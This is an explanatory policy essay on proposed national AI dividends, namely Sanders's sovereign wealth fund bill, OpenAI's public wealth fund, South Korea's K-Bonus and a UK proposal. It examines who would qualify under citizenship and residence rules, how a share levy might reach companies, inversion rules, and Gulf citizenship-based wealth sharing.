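# Who gets paid by a national AI dividend: jurisdiction, residency and migration

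## What a national AI dividend is, and who the current proposals would pay

A national AI dividend is a regular payment that a government makes to individuals out of the profits, taxes or shares of artificial intelligence companies. In 2026, politicians in the United States, Britain and South Korea proposed such payments or funds, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its own version. All are still proposals. They share the premise that AI may bring very large gains to a few companies and their shareholders, perhaps while other people lose their jobs, and that the public should get some of those gains directly.

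Several of the proposals run the money through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns serve public purposes. Sixty-seven countries have at least one, according to the findings in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. Six American states hold more than $300 billion in theirs. These state funds mostly pay for services rather than cheques. Texas and New Mexico, for example, have used theirs mainly for education (Munis, 2026, *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*). Alaska, the exception, pays a yearly cash dividend from its oil fund and is the closest thing to a working model.

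A dividend resembles welfare and basic income, but the differences matter for deciding who should get it. Welfare goes to people with a defined need and stops when the need ends. A basic income goes to everyone, with no test of need or work, but its designers usually pick the amount first and then look for taxes to cover it. A dividend is whatever the fund or tax yields that year, divided by the number of people with a right to it, so it rises and falls with the fortunes of AI companies and isn't guaranteed to cover living costs. Most AI dividends are closest to "citizens' equity", an approach mentioned in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, in which the government acquires shares or other assets and spreads the benefits across the population.

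Welfare is justified by need, and a government normally looks after need among the people who live under it. A dividend is justified by something more like ownership. Shareholders keep their shares when they move abroad, and their new neighbours don't gain any. Taken strictly, that reasoning favours paying citizens wherever they live. It isn't decisive, though, because Alaska also treats its people as owners of the oil but pays them only while they are residents.

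The membership rule determines who has a right to the payment. Its two simple versions are a citizens-only rule, which pays only nationals, and a residence rule, which pays people who live in the territory, whether or not they are citizens.

### The people each proposal names

Sanders's bill is the most detailed proposal, but it doesn't define who would qualify for payments. Large AI companies would give half their shares to a federal fund, and Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs. Section 9512(d) lists two uses for the money, "direct payments to the American people" and a decent standard of living for "every man, woman and child in the United States". Those are different groups. A Filipino nurse working in Ohio on a temporary visa is in the United States, but many people would not count that nurse among the American people. An American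 who has retired to Lisbon is one of the American people but is not in the United States.

On a close reading, the bill ties cash to "the American people" and ties health care, education, housing and a habitable environment to every person in the United States. The drafters probably didn't intend to give cheques to citizens and services to residents, though the text allows that reading and it would be a coherent policy. The bill defines an AI company at length but doesn't define "the American people", and it leaves the details to "such manner as Congress may provide". The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary* also has "every American" where the bill has every person in the United States, which suggests the phrases were used interchangeably.

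The bill's stated reasons would cover more people than either phrase does. Its findings describe AI as a product of humanity's collective knowledge and conclude that the wealth must "benefit humanity". If people earn a share by writing the books and code that trained the models, then a programmer in Lagos whose code was used has earned one too. Proposals to pay people regardless of country start from this argument.

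BillTrack50's tracker page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since it went to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June. Munis judged it unlikely to become law. If both houses do not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

President Trump has also talked about government stakes in AI companies, but the Congressional Research Service found no published details as of July 2026. According to Munis, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours using the equity to fund Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, so eligibility would depend partly on age. Under a separate order from February 2025, officials were to plan a national sovereign wealth fund, but Columbia Gorge News reported that no such fund existed as of June 2026.

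OpenAI's wording is the clearest. Its Public Wealth Fund, as Sanders's bill quotes it, would give "every citizen" a stake in economic growth from AI. Read literally, this covers only citizens, including those abroad. The stake could be an account that nobody can draw on for decades rather than a cheque. OpenAI may not have had foreigners in mind when it chose the word "citizen", because the page that presents the ideas, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), also gives the aim as AI that "benefits everyone". The page describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and there is no bill to create the fund. By June 2026 the company had received more than 400 responses, closed its inbox and begun choosing grant recipients for further work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has told Sanders that the public should hold equity in AI companies, though not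 50%.

Applied literally to particular people, the American phrases give these results:

| Person | "every citizen" (OpenAI) | "in the United States" (Sanders, living standards) | "the American people" (Sanders, cash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen living in Ohio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Citizen living in Lisbon | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Permanent resident in Ohio | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Nurse on a temporary visa in Ohio | No | Yes | Unclear |
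| Immigrant without legal status in Ohio | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Tourist in Ohio for a week | No | Yes | Probably not |

Nobody intends to pay tourists, so the last row shows that "in the United States" has to mean something like "living in the United States". Someone then has to define what counts as living there.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, proposed a payment that would start only in bad times. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reported the plan in April, when Bores was running for Congress. In his essay *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores compares it to fire insurance and lists the economic triggers: a sustained fall in the share of people working or seeking work, squeezed wages in affected sectors, or fast productivity growth without matching job growth. Once the economy crosses those thresholds, the money would go to "direct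 payments to Americans", retraining and education, and public oversight of AI. He does not specify an amount.

"Americans" has the same ambiguity as Sanders's phrase. US labour force statistics include immigrants who are not citizens, so if Congress took "Americans" to mean citizens, a non-citizen's lost job could help trigger a payment that the non-citizen would not receive. Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June (Washington Examiner, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, 2026), so he will not be in the next Congress to introduce the plan.

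South Korea has come closest to paying something, though its proposals are smaller and less regular than a full dividend. The money comes from taxes on the profits of chipmakers, chiefly Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, whose memory chips go into AI data centres. In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, then the president's policy chief, suggested a "national dividend" from the windfall. According to the Taipei Times, he listed start-up support for young people, basic income for farming and fishing communities, help for artists and stronger pensions as its uses. These are payments to chosen groups, so the idea was closer to welfare than to a dividend. In July President Lee Jae Myung instead said he would create a "future response fund" to invest in new industries and policies for the young, as The Korea Times' *Lee says will create 'future response' fund using extra tax revenue* (2026) reported.

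The idea of a cash payment returned at the end of November, when Kim Min-seok, who leads the ruling Democratic Party, said the government should consider a national dividend or "K-Bonus" because real household incomes were falling. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) reports some analysts' calculation that a fifth of the fund's planned spending for 2027, about 7.8 trillion won, would give each person around 150,000 won (roughly $114), apparently once. That implies about 52 million recipients, roughly the country's whole population, but the estimate is too rough to show whether the analysts meant to include foreign residents. The Korean term, *gungmin baedang*, suggests a payment to nationals, since *gungmin* is the constitution's word for the people of the state.

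For now, it is doubtful that anyone will receive the K-Bonus. The fund's managers may shift up to 20% of spending between existing programmes, but Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute told Kim that they cannot use this power to start a new one, so parliament would have to pass a supplementary budget. As of 1 December, parliament had not passed the law creating the fund, and 이 (2026) wrote in *‘K보너스’ 던지고 한발 뺀 김민석… 미래기금 믿고 추경카드 염두 뒀나*, a report in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, that adding a new cash programme to the 2027 budget at that stage was close to impossible. The opposition calls the bonus a vote-buying handout and warns that it would raise inflation.

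In Britain, Liam Byrne, a member of parliament, suggested a National AI Dividend Fund in August, but it is not government policy. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) argues that Britons will resist AI unless they see something in it for themselves, and cites a King's College London poll in which only 7% expected society to share the benefits fairly. He defines the fund by what goes into it, which is a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help to create private value. That definition would allow cheques, cheaper electricity or better schools, for citizens or for residents. The fund would expand the UK Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million venture fund that the government launched in 2026 to back domestic start-ups.

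### The example fund

None of these texts specifies both an amount and who would receive it, so an example is useful. Sanders has estimated that his fund would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 share prices. If a fund of that size paid out 5% a year, it would distribute $350 billion. Divided among roughly 340 million US residents, that is about $1,030 a year each, or $86 a month. A household of four would get a little over $4,100 a year. Sanders rounds the figure to $1,000 a person.

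The payment is the payout rate times the fund's value, divided by the number of recipients, so a change in any of these changes the payment. If the fund's value fell by a quarter, from $7 trillion to $5.25 trillion, and stayed there, the payment would drop to about $770. Sanders's bill would soften the drop in the first year by averaging the fund's value over the month-ends of the year. If the fall came halfway through the year, everyone would get about $900 that year and $770 the next. With the fund still at $7 trillion, the payment would be about $515 if Congress spent half the payout on health care and housing, which the bill allows. It would be about $1,320 if only adults, roughly 265 million people, were paid.

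Suppose the membership rule lets in another 10 million people. The payment falls from about $1,030 to $1,000, so each existing recipient loses about $30 a year, while each of the 10 million gains $1,000. Leaving out 10 million people raises everyone else's payment by about $30. The choice between paying only citizens and paying all residents therefore hardly changes most recipients' payments, but it decides whether people near the line are paid at all. With a payment of this size, the expense of paying a few million more residents is a fairly weak argument for excluding them. Stronger arguments would have to come from fairness, the law, or the prospect that the payment itself would attract people to the country.

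The $350 billion is also uncertain. Munis points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most valuable companies in question, are not profitable, and companies without profits seldom pay dividends. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares. When asked what happens if the profits never come, Sanders answered, "We will see what happens". The example fund therefore represents a successful dividend, the case where the choice of recipients matters most.

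### The decisions a legislator has to take

To turn a phrase like "the American people" into a statute, a legislator has to make a series of decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones. The first is where the money will come from. A headquarters country, where an AI company is incorporated or managed, can tax the company or take shares in it in ways that may not be open to a market country, which has only the company's customers. The legislator then chooses between a citizens-only rule and a residence rule. A residence rule needs a residence test, meaning the evidence a person must give to count as living there, and possibly a waiting period before newcomers get paid. Courts may strike down the waiting period or the exclusion of foreigners, so the legislator needs to know what they have allowed before relying on either.

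How strict the eligibility rule should be depends partly on how many people would move to get the money, which governments should estimate rather than assume. Countries without AI companies must choose between raising what they can from AI sales at home and pressing for a share of what other countries collect, possibly as a global dividend that pays people of any nationality. All of these choices leave some people out, within countries and between them, and governments also have to consider how those people will react.

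## Which AI wealth a government can reach

A government can pay out only what it collects, and it can collect only from companies it has some power over. Incorporation usually gives it the most power, because a company exists under the law of the place that registered it, and the legislature there can rewrite the rules for its shares. Many countries also tax a company as a resident if its directors run it from their territory, where local courts can reach those directors in person. The United States determines a company's tax residence by incorporation alone, which is why some American companies have reincorporated abroad without moving their staff. Assets within a country give its government narrower power. It can tax a data centre or the electricity the centre uses, but that gives it no claim on the rest of the company. Sales usually give a government the least power, since it can only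 tax the transaction or keep the seller out, and the seller may choose to avoid a small market.

A company might be incorporated in Delaware and run from San Francisco, with its patents in an Irish subsidiary, a data centre in a Gulf state and some customers in Kenya. All four countries would have some jurisdiction over it, but how much each could collect would depend on the method. A compulsory levy in shares depends on where the company is incorporated, while ordinary corporate tax depends on where it records its profits. A donated stake requires no jurisdiction, because the company agrees to it.

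### The Sanders levy

Under Sanders's bill, a company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts makes a one-time payment of enough newly issued shares to give the Treasury half the company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from a US think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares must create 100 new ones rather than hand over 50 existing ones. If the example company has 100 shares, each is worth $4 billion before the levy and, if the company's total market value doesn't change, $2 billion afterwards. The company loses no cash, and its owners bear the cost in proportion to their holdings.

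The test counts receipts, so a company that loses money still pays. It covers developers of large models, data centre operators, robotics companies and makers of AI chips and computers. A company that mixes AI with other business must split the two within 90 days, and the levy then falls on the AI part. Businesses that buy more than about $25 million of AI products a year must report their suppliers to the tax authorities, so the Treasury would not have to rely on AI companies to identify themselves. If a company underpays, the penalty formula uses 60% instead of 50%, which could give the government control of the company rather than half-ownership.

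The idea comes from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. They argue in *Sharing the Algorithm* that a tax paid in shares avoids a well-known weakness of corporate tax, which struggles to reach foreign activities and foreign investors. The parent company's shares represent everything the group owns worldwide, and new shares dilute every investor in the same proportion. If a Saudi state fund owned 10% of the example company, the US government couldn't charge the fund a wealth tax, but the levy would cut its holding to 5%, worth $20 billion instead of $40 billion. Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not envisage a controlling stake, however, and Sanders's 50% is just short of one.

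In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) argues that a government whose shares pay no dividends must either sell them to get cash, and may eventually have none left, or force the companies to pay dividends. The bill bars payouts that require selling shares, so the money would have to come from dividends or, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest, from borrowing against the shares. Private owners would hold the other half of the shares and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year for the example fund to receive its $350 billion.

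The levy also applies to every later share issue. Suppose the example company, which has 200 shares worth $2 billion each, raises $20 billion from new investors. For each share it sells, it must give the Treasury another. The company is then worth $420 billion, with $20 billion held by the new investors, $210 billion by the Treasury and $190 billion by the original owners. The original owners have lost $10 billion to the Treasury, half of the money raised. This continuing charge could discourage investment more than the initial levy, which falls on money that people have already invested. The charge matters a good deal for companies that *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) calls "high-growth and cash-hungry".

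Owners would certainly go to court over a levy paid in shares. The US government may tax without compensation, but it must pay for specific property that it takes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect owners to argue that the levy is a taking, and they think the hardest question is whether shares are interchangeable enough to count as money. Investors generally treat listed shares as interchangeable, but shares in a private company would be a harder case. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision upholding a Maryland tax payable in oyster shells as a precedent for taxes in kind.

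### Whether the levy reaches foreign companies

Read literally, the bill before the U.S. Senate covers foreign companies. It applies to "any corporation or partnership" over the receipts threshold, and it doesn't require the company to be American or the receipts to come from American customers. On that reading, the Treasury could demand half of a Chinese AI lab. It could also demand half of Samsung's chip business, after giving Samsung 90 days to separate that business from its phone business.

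The drafters probably did not mean the levy to apply to foreign companies. The U.S. Senate bill summary describes the targets as "the largest AI companies in America", and Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, also interprets the bill as aimed at domestic AI activity. The bill treats companies that move abroad as US companies, a rule that would be largely unnecessary if foreign companies already owed the levy. US courts also presume that a statute applies only within US territory unless it clearly indicates otherwise.

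Enforcement would largely determine which companies a government can reach. Congress can order a Delaware company to create shares regardless of its charter, and the bill does so. Congress can't do the same to a Korean company, because its shares exist under Korean law. The United States would have to use indirect pressure, such as collecting fines from the company's American assets or excluding it from the American market, which the bill doesn't provide for.

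American subsidiaries of foreign groups are easier to reach. They are US corporations, and because the bill adds up receipts across companies under common control, even a fairly small one might qualify. My best reading is therefore that the levy covers American companies, including everything they own abroad, and foreign groups only for what they hold through US subsidiaries. Congress could clarify this by adding a sentence to the bill.

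### Companies that move abroad

An obvious way to avoid the levy is an inversion, in which a company moves its legal home abroad while its owners or business stay largely the same. US law already treats the new foreign parent as a US company if the old shareholders end up with at least 80% of it. Sanders's bill keeps that threshold for other industries and adds a stricter rule for AI companies.

1. The rule applies when a foreign corporation acquires substantially all the property of a US AI company, directly or indirectly, in one deal or a planned series.
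2. If the AI company's former shareholders then hold more than 50% of the foreign corporation, by votes or by value, because of their old shares, the move counts as an inversion.
3. If they hold 50% or less, it still counts when the group's management is primarily in the United States and the group also has significant business there. Significant means at least 25% of any one of four things: employees, pay, assets or income.
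4. In either case the company escapes if it has substantial business in its new home country. Regulations in force in January 2017 define this, and they require 25% of all four in that country.

A company covered by the rule counts as a US company under the entire federal tax code, so it owes both the levy and ordinary US corporate tax.

The example company could not escape by putting an Irish parent on top and swapping shares one for one. Its old owners would hold 100% of the new parent, and its patents would not qualify it for the Irish exception, because the 2017 regulations count only physical assets and assign income to the places where outside customers are. A parent in the Gulf state might pass the asset test because of the data centre, but it would fail the staff test.

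A merger is a more promising way to avoid the levy. If the company combined with a foreign one worth $450 billion, its former shareholders would own 47% of the merged group and pass the ownership test. Whether the group owed the levy would then depend on where its management was based. The bill tells the Treasury to treat a company as US-managed if substantially all the senior people who make its day-to-day strategic, financial and operational decisions are based in the United States, whatever their titles. If those people stayed in San Francisco, the group would owe the levy. If enough of them moved to London, it might not, even with most of its engineers still in California. The Treasury could write broader regulations, and would probably need to.

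The rule doesn't apply to a company that was never American. If researchers leave a US lab and found a new one in London or Abu Dhabi, no foreign corporation has acquired a US company. It also isn't clear how the rule would treat a company that left before the levy took effect, 90 days after enactment. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest applying the tax retroactively if necessary to stop avoidance, but the bill doesn't explicitly provide for that.

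### How much capital would leave

The bill guards against existing companies moving abroad better than critics' forecasts suggest. Some critics quoted by Columbia Gorge News said the levy would lead to offshoring, and *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that it would hand China the lead in AI. But a large lab can't easily relocate its management and find a foreign merger partner bigger than itself within a few months. Leaving after the levy would achieve little, because the Treasury would already own half the shares and could vote against the move.

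New companies and new investment are the bigger problem. A founder who hasn't yet incorporated can choose another country at almost no cost, and an investor who expects to lose half of any successful stake can put the money elsewhere. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who had a smaller stake in mind, accept that their tax would reduce investment in AI but think the returns are attractive enough to withstand it. Warning signs would be AI start-ups registering abroad, executives relocating before a vote, and American labs borrowing instead of selling shares.

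The payment could also fall even if no company left. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the levy would probably depress the valuations behind Sanders's $7 trillion figure. If they fell by 20%, the example fund would be worth $5.6 trillion and the payment would drop from about $1,030 to $825. The loss could be much larger than that. A lower rate would weaken the reason to leave, and a levy of 10% or 20% would reach just as far abroad as one of 50%, because the reach comes from collecting the tax in shares.

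### A donated stake

OpenAI has proposed giving the government 5% of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) bases the $42.6 billion figure on investors' $852 billion valuation of OpenAI in March, and reports that a new public wealth vehicle would hold the shares. To give away 5%, a company creates about 5.3 new shares for every 100 that exist, compared with 100 under Sanders's levy.

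With a 5% annual payout, OpenAI's stake would pay about $2.1 billion a year, or $6 for each US resident. If every company behind Sanders's estimate gave 5%, the fund would hold $700 billion and pay each resident about $103 a year, but that is unlikely on present evidence. OpenAI wants other labs to contribute similar stakes, but in July Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. According to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026), industry sources put the likely stake at 1% to 5%.

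Donation avoids the objection that the government is taking property, and a company has no reason to relocate to escape its own offer. Wherever it is based, it could give shares to Kenya as easily as to the United States. But the donor decides how much to give and on what terms. Prospect suggests that Altman may regard giving 5% as cheap insurance against regulation, or as a way to encourage Washington to ban Chinese competitors' models. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, call the voluntary approach a mistake and want a tax instead.

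A gift of OpenAI shares would also need a law to turn it into a dividend. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has made 30 deals for stakes in companies, worth $27 billion. Schena notes that any income from government shareholdings goes back to the government with no defined use. Without a new law, the same would presumably happen to income from the OpenAI shares.

### Corporate tax and the Korean surplus

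Ordinary corporate tax needs no new powers and already works something like a shareholding. Avi-Yonah recalls the economist Dean Baker's argument that the 21% US corporate tax makes the government a partner that shares in a company's profits and, through deductions in later years, some of its losses. But a company without profits pays nothing, and AI companies would need about $1.7 trillion of taxable profit a year for a 21% tax to raise the example fund's $350 billion. Some of the tax on AI companies is already in the budget, so paying a dividend from existing revenue would leave less for other spending.

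South Korea's annual national tax receipts had been between 340 and 370 trillion won since 2023. Jo (2026), in *Korea weighs how to use Samsung, SK hynix-driven tax windfall*, reported a projection of at least 415 trillion for 2026, with some forecasts as high as 500 trillion. Samsung and SK hynix are Korean companies with very large profits, so the state could tax them without having to collect from anyone abroad. An extra 45 trillion won above 370 trillion is about 870,000 won for each person in the country, and an extra 130 trillion is about 2.5 million. But the government could not freely distribute either sum, because Korean law requires surplus tax revenue to go first to grants for local government and education, then to repayment of public debt.

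Kim Yong-beom floated his national dividend on Facebook on 11 May, and the next day Korea's main share index, the Kospi, fell by as much as 5.1%. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026), it recovered part of the loss after Kim explained that he meant surplus tax revenue. The president's office called the post a personal opinion. Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) says that foreign media named the proposal as one of several reasons for the fall. A labour dispute at Samsung was also worrying investors at the time, so the 5.1% isn't a clean measure of what a dividend costs shareholders. The recovery is more informative because it suggests that investors feared a new claim on company profits and cared less about how the government would spend taxes it was going to collect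 anyway.

By the end of May, the finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, planned to save part of any future surplus in a sovereign wealth fund rather than pay it out. The fund would also hold shares that the government already receives from some taxpayers in place of cash. The president's "future response fund" followed in July, and the K-Bonus would have to come out of that. Korea's version is easy to collect, but it depends on the chip cycle. Park Su-young, an opposition lawmaker, objected that nobody knows when the boom will end, and a payment set in a record year would be hard to keep up afterward.

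### The state as shareholder and regulator

A government that owns shares in AI companies gains when they become more valuable, but it also writes the rules that can lower their value. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) expect such a government to loosen regulation, suppress competition and encourage careless adoption of AI. They think Norway's shareholdings in oil companies have had this sort of effect. They would rather tax the energy that data centres use and have public institutions build their own AI models. A company also can't escape an energy tax by reincorporating, although it can build its next data centre in another country.

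With the example fund, a safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by 10% would cost each resident about $103 a year, or $412 for a household of four, which voters would notice. If the government held 5% of each company instead of 50%, the rule would cost each resident about $10 a year. The objection is therefore much stronger against Sanders's levy than against Altman's offer, even though Altman's offer looks more like an attempt to buy favour.

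The bill has some protection against this. An independent commission would vote the shares with a duty to promote public safety, worker welfare and three other goals, and the directors it appoints could put those goals above profit without legal liability. Commissioners could not own AI shares. The American Action Forum objects to these provisions, arguing that political goals would override sound business and that one owner with seats on every rival's board would lead the companies to coordinate despite the bill's ban on doing so.

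These safeguards bind the commission, but Congress, not the commission, regulates AI and would decide how to spend the payout each year. A member who voted for a strict AI law could be accused of cutting the dividend. Ordinary corporate tax creates a milder form of this conflict, because the state loses revenue when profits fall, but the state's interest is spread across the whole economy and no voter receives a cheque that depends on how an AI company performs. Avi-Yonah raises an opposite pressure, since voters may blame a part-owner government for serious harm from AI. He would like the state to have more control than the levy's designers proposed, through a "golden share" that carries special rights. On balance, the conflict of interest seems a good reason to prefer a smaller stake or a tax rather than half of every company, but not a decisive reason against owning any shares.

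### One company and four countries

To see what each state could collect from the example company, suppose it makes $10 billion of profit a year. It records $4 billion in the United States, $5 billion in Ireland, where a subsidiary charges the rest of the group for using its patents, and $1 billion in the Gulf. It sells $100 million of services to Kenyans over the internet but records no profit in Kenya. The tax rates below are round figures for illustration, except the US rate, and the calculations leave out the extra US tax on some foreign profits.

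| Country | Its hold on the company | What it can claim | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Incorporation, management | Levy: half the shares of the whole group | $200 billion, once |
| United States | Profit recorded there | 21% of $4 billion | $840 million a year |
| Ireland | Subsidiary that owns the patents | 15% of $5 billion | $750 million a year |
| Gulf state | Data centre | 15% of $1 billion | $150 million a year |
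| Kenya | Sales to customers | 3% of $100 million in sales | $3 million a year |

The levy is by far the largest claim, and only the headquarters country can impose it on the whole group, but it is worth less in cash than it looks. The company has about $8.3 billion left after all these taxes, so even if it paid out everything, the American fund would receive $4.1 billion. A 5% payout on the fund's shares would be $10 billion. The difference would have to come from borrowing, or Congress would have to spend less.

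Ireland's $750 million is about $140 per resident, while the American fund's $4.1 billion is about $12 per US resident. A small country that hosts a company's patents can raise a lot per resident from ordinary corporate tax, at least until the company moves the patents. Ireland could in principle copy the levy and demand half the shares of the Irish subsidiary, but the subsidiary's patents are easier to move than the company's headquarters. The Gulf state's data centre is harder to move once built, and the state can also charge for land and power.

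Kenya's $3 million comes to about five cents a person. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models the underlying problem. In the model, foreigners own a share of a country's AI, and the income from that share goes abroad. If foreigners own all of it, residents get no ownership income from AI, however much they use it, and the government has to fund any public payment from whatever it can tax.

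The claims also affect one another, because Irish, Gulf and Kenyan taxes come out before the parent company can pay its shareholders, including the American fund. If Kenya raised its tax by $1 million and the company could not pass the cost on to Kenyan customers, the fund's half of the profit would fall by $500,000. A headquarters country that takes a half stake in its AI companies therefore has a financial reason to oppose taxes on them in other countries.

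## Paying citizens only

A citizens-only rule is the shortest membership rule a government can write for an AI dividend, and its main practical advantage is that governments already record citizenship. They register births, issue passports and list the people they naturalise, and a person's citizenship seldom changes from one year to the next. Under a residence rule, officials have to find out every year whether each person still lives in the country, whereas officials who pay every citizen, wherever they live, mostly have to check that the person is alive and hasn't claimed twice. Citizenship records can still be messy. The United States, for example, has no single register of citizens, and millions of adult citizens couldn't quickly produce a passport or birth certificate, though each person only has to sort that out once.

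The rule also lets the legislature control how many people it pays. Nobody qualifies just by moving to the country, so the number of recipients changes only with births, deaths and naturalisations. This removes most of the welfare magnet effect, which is migration caused by differences in public payments between places.

Supporters who see the dividend as a return on shared property can add that citizens elect the government that manages the fund and would bear the consequences if the fund failed. This is a decent reason to pay citizens, including those abroad, but a weaker reason to pay nobody else, because company owners often give shares to their employees.

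The main problem with paying only citizens is that it excludes noncitizens who work in the country. Suppose the Filipino nurse in Ohio becomes a permanent resident and works and pays federal income tax there for 20 years, but never becomes a citizen. The nurse gets nothing. A man born in Ohio whose parents moved to France when he was a baby, and who has never worked in America, gets the full payment every year. If the dividend is a reward for contributing, the rule pays the wrong person. If it belongs to members of the nation, the result is consistent, but a defender still has to explain why a birthplace counts for more than 20 years of work.

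How harsh a citizens-only rule is depends on how hard it is to become a citizen. A permanent resident of the United States can usually apply after five years, and about nine million people are eligible now. An online application cost $710 in 2025, which one year's payment from the example fund would cover. For permanent residents, an American citizens-only rule would therefore work much like a residence rule with a long waiting period. People on temporary visas and people without legal status would have no such route. In a country that almost never naturalises anyone, the exclusion would last for generations unless courts stopped it, as they might under EU law for nationals of other member states.

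The rule also gives existing citizens a small reason to oppose naturalisation, because every new citizen makes their own payment slightly smaller.

### How much the payment changes

About 25 million of the roughly 340 million people in the United States are not citizens. The government keeps no count of Americans abroad, and estimates run from about 4 million to 9 million. Dividing the example fund's $350 billion among different groups gives these payments:

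| Who is paid | Recipients | Payment a year |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 340 million | $1,030 |
| Citizens living in the US | 315 million | $1,110 |
| All citizens, with 5 million abroad | 320 million | $1,095 |
| All citizens, with 9 million abroad | 324 million | $1,080 |
| All residents, plus 5 million citizens abroad | 345 million | $1,015 |

Excluding non-citizens raises each citizen's payment by about $80 a year. A household of four citizens gains about $325 a year, while a household of two citizens and two non-citizens loses about $1,900. Adding 5 million citizens abroad reduces the gain per citizen by about $17.

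Paying only citizens would raise each payment slightly in the US, where non-citizens are about 7% of residents. Where non-citizens are most of the population, excluding them more than doubles each payment. The six Gulf states (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman) have shared out oil wealth by nationality for decades, and non-citizens are the majority in all of them except Saudi Arabia and Oman. According to bpb (2012), Germany's federal agency for civic education, foreigners became a majority of residents in Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates after the oil boom of October 1973.

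The last column of the table below shows what each citizen would receive under a citizens-only rule if a residence rule paid everyone $1,000. The Kuwaiti share comes from June 2026 figures in Madhyamam's *Indians remain Kuwait's largest expatriate community as population reaches 5.31 million*. The shares for Saudi Arabia, Oman and Bahrain come from *GCC*, a 2024 table by GLMM, a research programme on Gulf migration. Neither Qatar nor the Emirates publishes the split between citizens and foreigners, so their shares are 2022 estimates from De Bel-Air (2025), *National and Foreign Populations in GCC Countries*.

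| Country | Citizens as a share of residents | Citizens-only payment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 93% | $1,080 |
| Oman | 57% | $1,760 |
| Saudi Arabia | 56% | $1,800 |
| Bahrain | 47% | $2,150 |
| Kuwait | 30% | $3,400 |
| United Arab Emirates | 13% | $7,700 |
| Qatar | 12% | $8,300 |

An American citizen would hardly notice if Congress switched to a residence rule. A Qatari would lose nearly nine-tenths of the payment.

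### What Gulf citizens get, and who counts as one

None of these states sends every citizen a yearly cheque. Kuwait came closest in 2011, when the emir, its hereditary ruler, gave each citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600 at the time) and more than a year of free staple foods. Citizens mostly receive their share as jobs and services. Global Payroll Association's *[Kuwait] Public-private employment divide persists* reports that 80% of working Kuwaitis are in the public sector and that foreigners fill 96% of private-sector jobs. Kuwaitis also get free schooling and health care, help with housing, and allowances for groups such as widows. Qatar gives its citizens land, cheap housing loans and free water and electricity. The Emirates offers housing support, marriage grants and wage top-ups for nationals who take private jobs.

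Kuwait has tied full citizenship to ancestry since 1959. That year's law recognised people who had settled before 1920 and stayed as Kuwaitis "by origin", according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. Everyone else needed a decree from the emir. Nationality passes mainly through the father. A 2026 revision tightened the rules further, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). A foreign wife no longer has the old route to citizenship through marriage, and a Kuwaiti woman with a foreign husband generally can't pass her nationality to her children. Naturalised citizens have three months to give up any other nationality, and neither they nor their descendants can vote or stand for office.

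Qatar's 2005 nationality law uses 1930 as its cut-off, requires 25 years of residence from foreigners and allows at most 50 naturalisations a year. At that rate, naturalising the country's present foreign residents would take more than 50,000 years. The Emirates normally requires 30 years of residence. Since 2021 its rulers have also been able to nominate investors, doctors, scientists and artists for citizenship, and these people may keep their old passports. Full benefits there depend on a "family book", a record of lineage that some passport holders lack, so the state can grant nationality without granting all the benefits. The Migration Policy Institute notes that Gulf governments still classify foreign residents as temporary workers, however long they stay.

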